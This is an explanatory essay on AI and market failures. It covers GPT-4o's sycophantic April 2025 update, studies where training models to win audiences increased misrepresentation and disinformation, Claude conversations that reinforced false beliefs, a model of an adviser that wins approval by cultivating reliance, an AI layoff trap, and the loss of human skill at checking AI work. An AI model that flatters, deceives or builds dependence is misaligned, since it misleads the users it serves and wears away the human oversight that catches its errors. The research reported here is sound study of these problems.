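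For a user, a month as the only person without TikTok is about $79 worse than a month in which nobody has it. Among users who would rather the platform did not exist, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok said they stay mainly because they fear missing out.

This also shows how a company can gain by doing harm. It can raise demand, $u - v$, by improving the app or by making life without it worse. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) points out that TikTok hides comments, and X hides full threads, from people without an account. Such features may bring in users and revenue even if every user would prefer that the app had never existed.

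The results cover one group of students over four weeks, and students may worry about missing out more than older adults do. The answers are also somewhat inconsistent. TikTok looked worse than Instagram in the answers about money, but when Bursztyn and colleagues asked directly, only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, compared with 57% of Instagram users. Still, only 5% of respondents said the same of a maps app, so the students were not just expressing a dislike of technology in general.

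Bursztyn and colleagues doubt that splitting the market among more competing platforms would by itself free users, since people could feel left out of several apps as easily as one. Some of them have founded a company, Nomo, that works with retailers and other firms to get groups of people to take time off social media together. If Nomo succeeds, the market will have provided the coordination that users lacked, but they say it is an open question whether it will be widely adopted.

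### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chat assistants do not keep users in quite this way, because someone can switch assistants without persuading friends to follow. In one case, users noticed a fault in an assistant and the company quickly fixed it.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

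OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version of ChatGPT. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its launch process and followed the trial users' preference. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that trial users were also more likely to come back to this version every day. Anthropic, a competitor, had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

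The most vocal users hated the update. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and restored an earlier version over the next day or so. In its first public statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It then promised to test for sycophancy and to treat behavioural faults as grounds for blocking a launch.

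So far this went much as Shlegeris would predict. But the version OpenAI restored, from late March, was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had blamed the last couple of updates. OpenAI kept the March version because going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Customers had got rid of flattery absurd enough to joke about, but a less obvious form remained in the default model until August.

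Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases cannot establish how often ChatGPT caused the crisis, but they show how a company can miss such harm. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and were not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

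### Models trained to win an audience

OpenAI did not intend to build a model that flatters users. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training a model to win customers, votes or attention makes it less honest as a by-product. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, do three tasks: write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They told the models to stay truthful.

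For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two versions. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 audience members with different personalities, who explained their thoughts and chose their preferred version. El and Zou then trained the first model to produce more text like the winning versions. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's thoughts. GPT-4o checked new messages for false or harmful content, and people checked the accuracy of its judgements.

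The table gives results for text feedback. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of contests against the untrained version.

| Task and harm | Model | Gain in win rate (points) | Harmful messages before | Harmful messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
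| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou also found that populist language increased in both models' campaign statements, as did encouragement of unsafe behaviour in their social media posts. Only Llama's social media posts became more accurate as they became more popular.

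Most of the increases are small in absolute terms, and they are not closely related to success. Qwen misrepresented products more often even though it had barely improved at selling. The abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it is by pairing a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. These figures come from two versions of Llama trained in different ways, and the version with the 6.3% gain had only a 5.7% rise in deceptive marketing.

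The gain in persuasion carried over to people in the one case that El and Zou checked. Participants who compared Llama's pitches from before and after training preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56%).

The simulation leaves out what happens after the sale. One trained model invented the claim that a watch case was made of silicone. A real buyer might return the case and leave a bad review, which would give the seller a reason to stop. Another trained model wrote that a bombing killed 80 people, when the source article gave at least 78. Hardly any readers would discover that error. The market is therefore more likely to correct the error about the watch case than the one about the death toll, although training produced both in the same way.

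### Conversations that weaken a user's own judgement

Simulated audiences cannot show how often people come to harm in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the researchers also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, but here the team studied the narrower question of whether a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, adopt the assistant's moral judgements, or act against their own values.

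Claude models screened the conversations and rated each risk from none to severe, and over 95% of their ratings were within one level of a human rater's. Even the most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in only 0.076% of conversations, but that would be about 76,000 a day for an assistant with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software, a topic that made up around 40% of use.

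The assistant agreed too readily with what people already believed more often than it made things up, which was rare. In some conversations it confirmed elaborate stories of persecution, and in others it wrote romantic messages that people apparently sent word for word. Users generally asked for this and rarely pushed back.

These figures mostly describe potential harm. Sharma and colleagues found signs in 0.048% of conversations that someone had actually adopted a distorted belief, and signs in 0.018% of actions that did not fit the person's values. They think these figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never tell the assistant.

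They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three types of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a larger share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. The ratings stayed above average even when users had visibly come to believe something false. They fell well below average when users had acted against their own values, often because those users said they regretted it. This is close to Wentworth's distinction. A company that followed the ratings would try to prevent messages that people regret sending, but would treat conversations that left users with false beliefs as successes.

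The risks became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not determine why. Different people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to confide in the assistant. People also choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer. The results come from a single assistant, too, so they suggest that user approval is a poor guide to this sort of harm but do not prove that users prefer harmful answers.

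Users probably rate harmful conversations highly largely because they give the rating when the conversation ends, before any damage to a friendship or a bank balance appears. They may never connect that damage with the conversation. Agreement is also pleasant, and having an assistant write a message saves effort. Someone who has come to depend on an assistant has more reason to keep using it and paying for it. So ratings, daily use and subscriptions may all go up while the user's judgement gets worse.

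### An adviser that gains when its user stops checking

Reliance can also build up over many conversations that are each harmless. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) gives the example of a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later cannot find the way alone.

In Oberman's model the adviser can only talk, and the person acts. Write $\varepsilon_t$ for the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice in round $t$. It changes according to

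$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta\,(1-\varepsilon_t)$$

where $\eta$ is how strongly a message builds reliance and $\delta$ is how fast reliance fades. The adviser earns approval in every round. It can give the most helpful answer, which builds no reliance, or a slightly less helpful one that does. The less helpful answer loses $c$ of approval now. But people who rely on an adviser question it less and rate it more highly, so each unit of reliance adds $\alpha$ to approval in every later round.

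Suppose that reliance does not fade, the person starts with none, and the adviser values approval in the next round at a fraction $\gamma$ of approval now. If the relationship has no fixed end, building reliance pays when

$$\frac{\alpha\,\eta\,\gamma}{1-\gamma} > c$$

Oberman sets $\alpha = 1$, $\eta = 0.01$ and $c = 0.1$, so building reliance can benefit the adviser only when $\gamma$ is above about 0.91. With $\gamma = 0.95$, one reliance-building message at the start of a 15-round session brings in 0.097 of extra approval over the remaining rounds, less than the 0.1 the adviser loses by sending it. In a 16-round session, the message brings in 0.102, which is more than the loss. The adviser's goal is the same in both sessions, but the extra round changes its best strategy. With no limit on the session, it would keep building reliance until the person followed it about 47% of the time.

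A safety test at launch could therefore find every single message harmless and miss the build-up. Oberman shows that a fixed cap on the adviser's influence limits how much control a person can lose from any point on. Wiping the adviser's memory often enough removes its incentive to build reliance. Neither measure makes up for the harm the advice has already done. A company that wiped the memory would also give up a useful feature, since people want an assistant that remembers them. OpenAI's April update included changes to memory, and the company said that memory sometimes made the flattery worse.

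Oberman's model is not based on data, and its result depends on the assumption that approval rises with reliance. The Claude ratings are consistent with that assumption but do not test it. The person in the model can only follow the advice or fall back on a plan made without it, so they cannot use the advice to think of something better. They also cannot switch to a rival adviser. The model leaves out that unused skills fade and that what the person wants may change, both of which could make the loss larger.

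### When users leave and developers act

Real users can switch to rivals, and developers have not simply followed the ratings. Anthropic employees helped to write *Who's in Charge?*, which is unflattering to Anthropic's product. *Who's in Charge?* also reports a test of a preference model, which is used in training to predict which answers people will like. Anthropic had trained this model to favour answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. On 360 artificial prompts designed to invite harmful deference, choosing the answers it scored highest barely changed how common such deference was. A developer can therefore avoid rewarding harmful deference as strongly as raw ratings might, although this model did not discourage it.

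OpenAI also studied its users, surveying more than 4,000 of them and following 981 people for a month with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though this may be because lonely or troubled people use it more. In August 2025 the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered users less and pushed back against delusions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at recognising mental health problems. OpenAI also published an estimate that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

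Publicity and lawsuits probably contributed to this. By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits, which made some of the harm costly to the company whether or not other customers minded it.

Some customers then complained that GPT-5 was cold and that they felt they had lost a friend. In October Altman said that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company let people choose a friendlier personality. A friendlier personality need not be harmful, since an assistant can be warm without agreeing to everything. But in the same month the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that competition was the strongest they had ever faced and that the safer model was not connecting with users. The goals in the accompanying memo included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Whether users came back each day was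 also one of the measures on which the flattering April update had beaten the alternatives.

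## Layoffs: when each firm's saving is every firm's lost customer

OpenAI watched its daily users closely because it lost business when they left. A firm that replaces its staff with AI may also reduce sales, but mostly those of other firms. A bank clerk who loses a job to AI spends less on meals out, clothes and phone contracts, and hardly any of that money would have gone to the bank. If thousands of firms make the same saving, they could all have fewer people able to buy what they sell.

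Companies lose money when layoffs reduce their customers' spending, but foreseeing this may not be enough to make them hold back. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026), every firm can see exactly how layoffs reduce spending, and every firm still automates more than is good for the firms' own profits.

### Why no firm holds back

The model has $N$ identical firms in one sector. Each starts with the same number of jobs, and each job is one task that a worker does for a wage $w$. AI can do the task at a cost $c$, so a firm saves $s = w - c$ for each task it automates. A firm that automates a share $\alpha$ of its tasks also pays an integration cost of $\frac{k}{2}\alpha^2$ per job. Each further task costs more to automate because some tasks are harder to hand over than others.

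Workers spend a share $\lambda$ of their income on the sector's products, while owners spend nothing there. Displaced workers recover a share $\eta$ of their old wage from new jobs, benefits or other sources. Each automated task therefore removes this much spending from the sector:

$$\ell = \lambda(1-\eta)w$$

The firms sell the same product at the same price, so they share the loss equally. The firm that automates a task bears only $\ell/N$ of the damage, and its rivals bear the rest. Suppose one firm automates a share $\alpha$ of its tasks and its rivals automate a share $\beta$ on average. Compared with a sector that has no automation, the firm's profit per job changes by

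$$s\alpha-\frac{k\alpha^2}{2}-\frac{\ell\alpha}{N}-\frac{(N-1)\,\ell\beta}{N}$$

The last term is the damage from rivals' automation, which the firm cannot affect. Automating slightly more adds $s-\ell/N-k\alpha$ to its profit, and it goes on until this reaches zero. If the firms instead chose one rate together to earn as much as possible in total, they would count the whole loss $\ell$. The two rates and the gap between them are

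$$\alpha_{\text{alone}}=\frac{s-\ell/N}{k},\qquad \alpha_{\text{joint}}=\frac{s-\ell}{k},\qquad \alpha_{\text{alone}}-\alpha_{\text{joint}}=\frac{\ell\,(1-1/N)}{k}$$

as long as both rates lie between 0 and 100%. Rivals' choices do not appear in the first formula, so a firm's best rate is the same whatever the others do. A public warning about disappearing customers would change nothing. Every firm could agree with it and go on automating at the same rate.

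Suppose the wage is 1 and AI costs 0.30 per task, so a firm saves 0.70 on each task it automates. Workers spend half their income in the sector, and displaced workers recover 30% of their old wage, so each automated task removes 0.35 of spending. With seven firms, the one that automates bears only 0.05 of that 0.35 loss. If $k$ is 1, each firm automates 65% of its tasks, although they would all earn the most if each automated 35%. Each firm then makes about 0.016 more per job than before AI, compared with 0.061 more if they all stopped at 35%. The original workforce's income also falls further, to about 55% of its old level instead of 76%.

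No firm can reach the better result alone. If one firm automates only 35% while the other six automate 65%, its profit per job ends up 0.029 lower than before AI. If all seven agree on 35% but one automates 65% anyway, that firm gains 0.106, and the gain for each of the others drops to 0.046.

More competition makes this worse. A single firm that owned the whole sector would bear all the damage and automate 35%. Two firms would automate 52.5% each, and a very large number of firms nearly 70%. Better AI does not help either. If AI also produces more per task than a worker, each firm automates further to take business from its rivals, but the gains in market share cancel out because they all do it.

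### A failure that disappears as automation gets easier

Integration costs will probably fall as AI systems get better at fitting into a company's work. The table shows the same example with lower values of $k$.

| Integration cost $k$ | Share each firm automates | Share that would earn firms most | Actual profit gain per job | Best possible gain per job | Workers' income, compared with before AI |
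|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 35% | 0.016 | 0.061 | 55% |
| 0.65 | 100% | 54% | 0.025 | 0.094 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 70% | 0.100 | 0.123 | 30% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 100% | 0.200 | 0.200 | 30% |

The firms' loss from not cooperating grows at first, then shrinks to zero at $k=0.3$. Each automated task still costs the firm's rivals 0.30, but automation has become so profitable that the firms would accept this damage from one another. Every worker has lost their job, and the firms could not have earned more by keeping any of them. In their June 2026 revision of the paper, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn against taking the zero gap as a sign that nothing is wrong.

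Anyone who tries to detect harm by checking whether firms are wasting money would find a failure in the first three rows but not in the last, where owners do best and workers are no better off than in the two rows above. To call the last row a failure, one has to count workers' income directly, though it need not count for much. Someone who valued a dollar of wages only a third as much as a dollar of profit would still want firms to stop automating at 39% of tasks when $k$ is 0.3.

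Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe the remaining problem as one of distribution, because the lost wages do not come back. It resembles Coles and Hammond's farm economy, in which landless people starve without any market failure. In both cases, the people who lose out cannot offer anyone a profitable trade that would change the outcome.

### Six remedies

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare six remedies by asking whether each would bring firms to the rate that earns them the most together. The standard is deliberately unfavourable to intervention, since it gives workers no weight. In the worked example with $k=1$, the remedies do the following:

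| Remedy | Share each firm automates | Share that would earn firms most |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% |
| Basic income for everyone | 65% | 35% |
| Tax on profits | 65% | 35% |
| Workers receive all the profits | 61% | 35% |
| Retraining that doubles income recovery to 60% | 67% | 50% |
| Agreement among four of the seven firms | 50% for members, 65% for others | 35% |
| Automation tax of 0.30 per task | 35% | 35% |

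A basic income gives everyone the same payment whether or not they have lost a job. It supports spending, but it raises a firm's sales by the same amount however many people the firm lays off, so it gives the firm no reason to lay off fewer. The extra spending could even attract new firms to the sector, and each firm would then bear a smaller share of the damage it does. Payments that go only to displaced workers do reduce $\ell$, because they replace lost income.

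A tax on profits takes the same fraction of whatever a firm earns, so it doesn't change which automation rate is most profitable for the firm.

Giving workers shares in their firms has some effect, because they spend part of the profits in the sector. But the effect is small even when workers receive all the profits, since much of their spending goes outside the sector or to rival firms. Firms would not offer the shares voluntarily, because in the example a firm that gives its workers a dollar gets back about seven cents in extra sales.

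Retraining narrows the gap even though firms automate slightly more, because each layoff does less damage. The gap would close if displaced workers earned as much as before, and if they earned more, firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that people who lost their jobs in the past usually suffered large, lasting losses of earnings. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), in the McKinsey report *Workforce in motion*, think the US economy could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces. But they estimate that about 11 million workers may have to change occupation, and that only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining.

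An agreement among firms would work if all seven joined and kept to it, but each would earn more by breaking it. Firms also cannot easily check how much work a rival has automated. By the time they found out, the rival would have spent the money on AI and would be unlikely to reverse the decision.

An automation tax is a charge per automated task, set equal to the harm that falls on the firm's rivals. In the example, this harm is 0.35 minus 0.05, or 0.30. The tax cuts the saving per task from 0.70 to 0.40, so each firm stops automating at 35% because automating more would lose it money. The tax is the only one of the six that closes the gap, because it charges each firm for that harm.

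Firms might still oppose the tax, because after paying it each would earn 0.044 less per job than before AI, even though the sector as a whole would be better off. But the tax would raise 0.105 per job. The government could refund 0.06 of this equally to all firms, leaving them as well off as without the tax, and still have 0.045 for displaced workers.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest spending the revenue on wage insurance and retraining, so that layoffs do less damage and the tax can fall over time. Collecting the tax would be difficult, because the government would need to know how many tasks each firm has automated. Payroll and purchasing records might help. If only one country introduced the tax, automated work could also move abroad.

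The tax stops working when automation becomes easy enough. At $k=0.3$, firms would pay 0.30 on every task and still automate all of them. In that case, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a basic income funded by a tax on profits, the two remedies that earlier had no effect on automation. Their advice therefore depends on how far automation has gone. It also leaves open whether people who live on such payments would keep any political voice.

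### Whether the lost spending comes back

The result depends on workers' lost spending leaving the sector for good. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that spending by owners makes little difference to how much firms automate. If owners spent half their profits in the sector, the seven firms would still automate 61% of their tasks. They add that wealthy owners tend to put extra income into luxuries, savings and assets, and that a maker of cheap clothes cannot quickly switch to selling yachts.

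They also argue that modeling a single sector understates the problem, because people who lose their jobs cut their spending everywhere. A model with several sectors can produce other losses. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) treats AI as an import that firms must pay for. In its model, displaced workers may suffer "double harm" because their real wages can fall when AI is cheap, and fall again if AI suppliers use their market power to raise prices.

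The treatment of prices is a more serious weakness. In the basic model, AI produces exactly as much as the workers it replaces, so firms still have the same amount to sell. When people spend less, the price falls until everything is sold. In the example, 65% automation makes each unit about 0.23 cheaper. Firms lose this money and their customers save it, but the model's measure of welfare adds up only wages and profits, so it leaves out the customers' saving. Oddly, even if AI were free, a planner who valued wages and profits equally would automate no tasks in the example. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that, in their extension to more productive AI, the measure similarly understates how much more people can buy.

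In one scenario, layoffs reduce spending, which leads to more layoffs, with nothing to stop the spiral. The economist Brian Albrecht replies in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, "There is a natural brake. It's called prices." When supply goes up, prices fall and people buy more. This is a good argument against a story in which AI produces more and more that nobody buys. It is less comforting for displaced workers, since someone whose income has fallen by 70% can buy as much as before only if prices fall by 70% too.

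Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think the deepest objection to the tax concerns interest rates. Owners save more of their income than workers do, so a shift from wages to profits increases saving. If interest rates are free to move, they fall until other people have borrowed and spent the extra savings. Some firms lose customers and others gain them, but total demand recovers, and the case for the tax disappears. The two accept this, but reply that the loss is real when interest rates are already near zero and cannot fall much further, or when displaced workers cannot borrow to get through the transition. Their model has no interest rate, so they have not derived this reply from it.

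Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, model the whole economy. Workers in their model spend everything they earn, while the owners of capital save part of their income. Each firm ignores the sales that other firms lose when it automates. If the central bank does nothing, demand falls, firms invest less, and the economy can go into a slump even as productivity rises. If the central bank keeps everyone in work, the same technology produces a boom.

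The bank may find this hard to do. At first, automation reduces the demand for labour, so real wages have to fall to keep people employed. Employers rarely cut pay in money terms, so the bank must tolerate some inflation to bring real wages down. Later, weak spending by workers may push the interest rate that the economy needs below zero, which is lower than the bank can set.

Fornaro and Wolf recommend employment subsidies or lower taxes on labour, which support workers' incomes and reduce firms' costs. In their model, these policies do not slow automation, because firms always automate as much as the technology allows. But in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, a subsidy of 0.30 for each task a person still does would have the same effect on automation as a tax of 0.30 on each task AI does. The subsidy would therefore also be a full remedy, although the automation tax is the only one among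 the six remedies they compare. The subsidy would cost the government money instead of raising it.

The boom in Fornaro and Wolf's model looks much like relative disempowerment. Workers receive a share of output equal to the share of tasks that firms have not automated. If that share falls from 60% to 50%, output has to grow by more than 20% before workers are better off. Fornaro and Wolf find that it does in the medium run. A central bank would count the policy as a success, because everyone has a job and workers consume more. But workers' share of the economy has permanently shrunk.

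### Workers who cannot borrow

In *Inefficient automation* (2025), Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi also conclude that firms automate too much, but for a different reason. They consider displaced workers who will eventually find new work but cannot borrow enough to support themselves until then. The firms that lay them off ignore this hardship. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas explain that this problem would arise even with only one firm, whereas the one they describe requires competition.

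The two models also differ in whom automation harms. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, firms lose money too, so a government that cared only about profits would still want less automation. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, the reason to slow down is to protect workers. A test based on profits would therefore not detect this harm, even while integration costs were still high. The harm is also transitional. People can borrow against future wages only if they will have them, so better access to credit would not help someone whose work AI had replaced permanently.

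### American jobs in late 2026

Some companies say they are replacing people with AI. Block, a payments company, cut about 4,000 of its 10,000 workers in February 2026, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Employers have reasons to blame AI even when it is only part of the cause. Many hired too many people during the pandemic, and *The Economics of AI Anxiety* (Brunner, 2026) cites an executive who told The Wall Street Journal that AI has provided "air cover" for cuts that were coming anyway. Investors in AI, by contrast, have an incentive to play down job losses. Fortune (2026) reports that David George of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz called the idea of an AI job apocalypse a "complete fantasy".

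Employment figures are a better guide than announcements from either side. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two organisations that study work, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million (about 4.5%) fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if growth had continued at its 2005 to 2019 pace. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

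The researchers say that companies mostly hired fewer of these workers rather than laying them off. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job postings aimed at beginners was 3% to 8% below its average for 2021 to 2026, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. This would make the harm harder to trace than a layoff, because a graduate who never gets a job may not know which employers would have been hiring without AI. The graduate would also get no severance pay.

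The estimate of 1.5 million depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The timing also suggests other causes at first, because ChatGPT was only about five months old in April 2023 and few firms could have replaced many people with AI by then.

Other evidence points to smaller effects. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reviewed the data for the Federal Reserve in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* and found small, somewhat mixed effects on the labour market. Most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. However, they finished most of the analysis in June, and AI has improved a good deal since then. In October job openings rose to 4.6% of all positions, the highest rate since May 2024. Finance and professional services led the increase,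 and Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, describes both as vulnerable to AI. One month of openings proves little, especially as the hiring rate did not rise with them. Official statistics may also be slow to pick up new kinds of work, as Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* discusses.

None of these figures shows that layoffs are reducing demand across the economy. So far AI seems to have increased it. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate what would have happened without the boom in data centres. Companies are spending about $840 billion a year on data centres and their equipment, but they import most of the equipment, so the boom has raised US output by only about 0.3%. Together, the boom and the accompanying rise in share prices have raised output by about 0.6%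 and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. Rising share prices add to demand because shareholders spend some of their gains, a possibility that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's basic model rules out.

Furman also notes that the economy was already at what the Federal Reserve considers full employment, with inflation above its target. Interest rates are therefore not stuck near zero, so the Federal Reserve could cut them if spending fell. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give two conditions under which lost spending is really lost, and this removes one of them. The other may still hold, since many people who lose their jobs cannot borrow much.

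However, Furman's estimates do not directly test the layoff trap. They cover data-centre construction and rising share prices, but leave out any effect of AI on productivity. They cannot show how much spending has been lost because firms used AI instead of keeping or hiring workers. The support for demand may also be temporary. Furman's simulation suggests that if the construction boom and the share gains both ended, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year. Any wages lost to AI would lower growth further.

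Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that displacement has not been large or fast enough so far for its effects to be visible, and that the effects may stay small if people find new work quickly. They suggest checking whether profits fall during mass layoffs in industries with many competing firms, such as customer support and software services. Cheaper production would normally raise profits, so a fall would be hard to explain in other ways.

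But profits can rise even when firms automate too much. In the worked example with $k=1$, they rise by 0.016 per job, so an analyst comparing company accounts from before and after would see a modest success. If AI cost 0.40 per task instead of 0.30, firms would automate 55% of their tasks and profits would fall by 0.014. The test could therefore detect the trap while AI was still fairly expensive but miss it once AI became cheaper, even though more people would then be out of work.

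## Keeping people able to check AI's work

Many people who keep their jobs after AI is introduced end up checking its work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this can go wrong in *Ironies of automation* (1983), an article about people who run automated industrial plants. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves operators to step in when something unusual happens, but they need the routine work to stay skilled. As the automatic system improves, they get less practice and are less prepared when it fails.

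Bainbridge also warned that automated plants of the time relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. So a company can seem well supervised for years after it stops producing people who could supervise it.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the argument to AI agents, which carry out many steps alone and ask a user to approve some of them. Users get so many requests that they stop paying attention to what they approve. Developers who oversee coding agents tend to assume that an agent will do what its plan describes, and that code is correct if it passes its tests. This inattention is a separate problem from lost skill, because even reviewers who know enough to spot an error can miss it if they have stopped looking. With either problem, the AI's decision goes through even though the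 company still has a person in charge.

### The reliability paradox

How much practice do people need to stay skilled? Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, derives an answer from a model by Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*. Suppose that staff work through a share $h$ of cases themselves and simply approve the AI's answer in the rest. They learn when the AI fails on a case they are working through, and they forget when they only approve. Write $p$ for the AI's failure rate, $f$ for how fast people learn from failures and $g$ for how fast they forget. Their skill stays the same when learning and forgetting are equal:

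$$f\,p\,h = g\,(1-h), \qquad \text{so} \qquad h = \frac{g}{fp+g}$$

If $f$ is 1 and $g$ is 0.1, people must work 33% of cases themselves when the AI fails 20% of the time, and 83% when it fails only 2% of the time. With a more reliable AI, people have fewer failures to learn from but forget just as quickly. Bauer calls this the reliability paradox.

Bauer roughly estimates the required share for five occupations, including about 75% in software development and 92% in radiology, where the AI is assumed to fail in 10% of cases. To preserve its radiologists' unaided skill, a hospital would need them to read more than nine scans in ten without decisive help from AI, which would remove most of the reason for buying it. The forgetting rate is uncertain, but raising or lowering it by half still leaves the required share in radiology between 85% and 94%.

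A more doubtful assumption is that people learn nothing from cases the AI gets right. Bauer also gives a version in which a correct case teaches a fraction $k$ of what a failure does. In the example above, this changes the results a great deal:

| AI failure rate | Required share if correct cases teach nothing ($k=0$) | If they teach a tenth as much as failures ($k=0.1$) | If they teach half as much ($k=0.5$) |
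|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 26% | 14% |
| 10% | 50% | 34% | 15% |
| 5% | 67% | 41% | 16% |
| 2% | 83% | 46% | 16% |

The required share still rises as the AI improves, but in the last column it hardly matters. Bauer thinks $k$ is close to zero and cites an experiment in which inexperienced readers of medical scans saw an AI's suggestions. Their ratings were correct 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. This shows that people defer to AI, but it doesn't show that they learn nothing from checking it. Bauer considers $k$ the most valuable number in the model to measure directly.

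Firms can also provide practice outside routine work. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point out that simulations and designed exercises may replace routine work as a source of practice, and that in medical education simulation has taught some specific skills better than traditional clinical training. So people can keep their skills even when AI rarely fails, provided that someone pays for the practice.

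### Why firms stop paying for practice

Singh and colleagues' model explains why a firm may not pay for practice. When a worker does a case that the AI would have done better, the firm loses output now and may have to pay the more skilled worker a higher wage later. In return, it gets someone who can take over when the AI fails. As failures become rarer, the firm needs this person less often and cuts back on practice. In the example above, when failures fall from 20% to 2%, people need more than twice as much practice, but the firm has only a tenth as many occasions to use their skill.

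Gan and Gan study a firm that has both human reviewers and an automated checker, which sometimes becomes unavailable. A better checker leaves fewer errors for the reviewers to find while it is working, so the firm gains less from keeping the reviewers skilled. In a numerical example, the firm with the weakest checker catches 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when the checker first fails. The firm with the best checker catches 99.3% while the checker works, but it gives its reviewers no routine practice and catches only 21.5% when the checker fails.

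The firm in this example bears the full cost of its errors and foresees the loss of skill. It still accepts that loss because the savings in ordinary times outweigh the cost of occasional bad periods. Requiring it to catch at least half of all errors during any failure would raise its costs by about 15%. If the errors hurt nobody else, an economist would have no reason to call the firm's choice a market failure. People lose something that does not appear in the firm's accounts, as they do in the layoff model once automation becomes easy.

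Retraining people after a failure takes time to help. Gan and Gan calculate that if training takes four periods to have any effect and staff lose 10% of their ability in each period, a firm must start with 37% more ability than it needs. An easier emergency measure is to have reviewers flag work more readily. Accepting false alarms on 20% of sound work instead of 5% raises worst-case detection from 21.5% to 50.6%.

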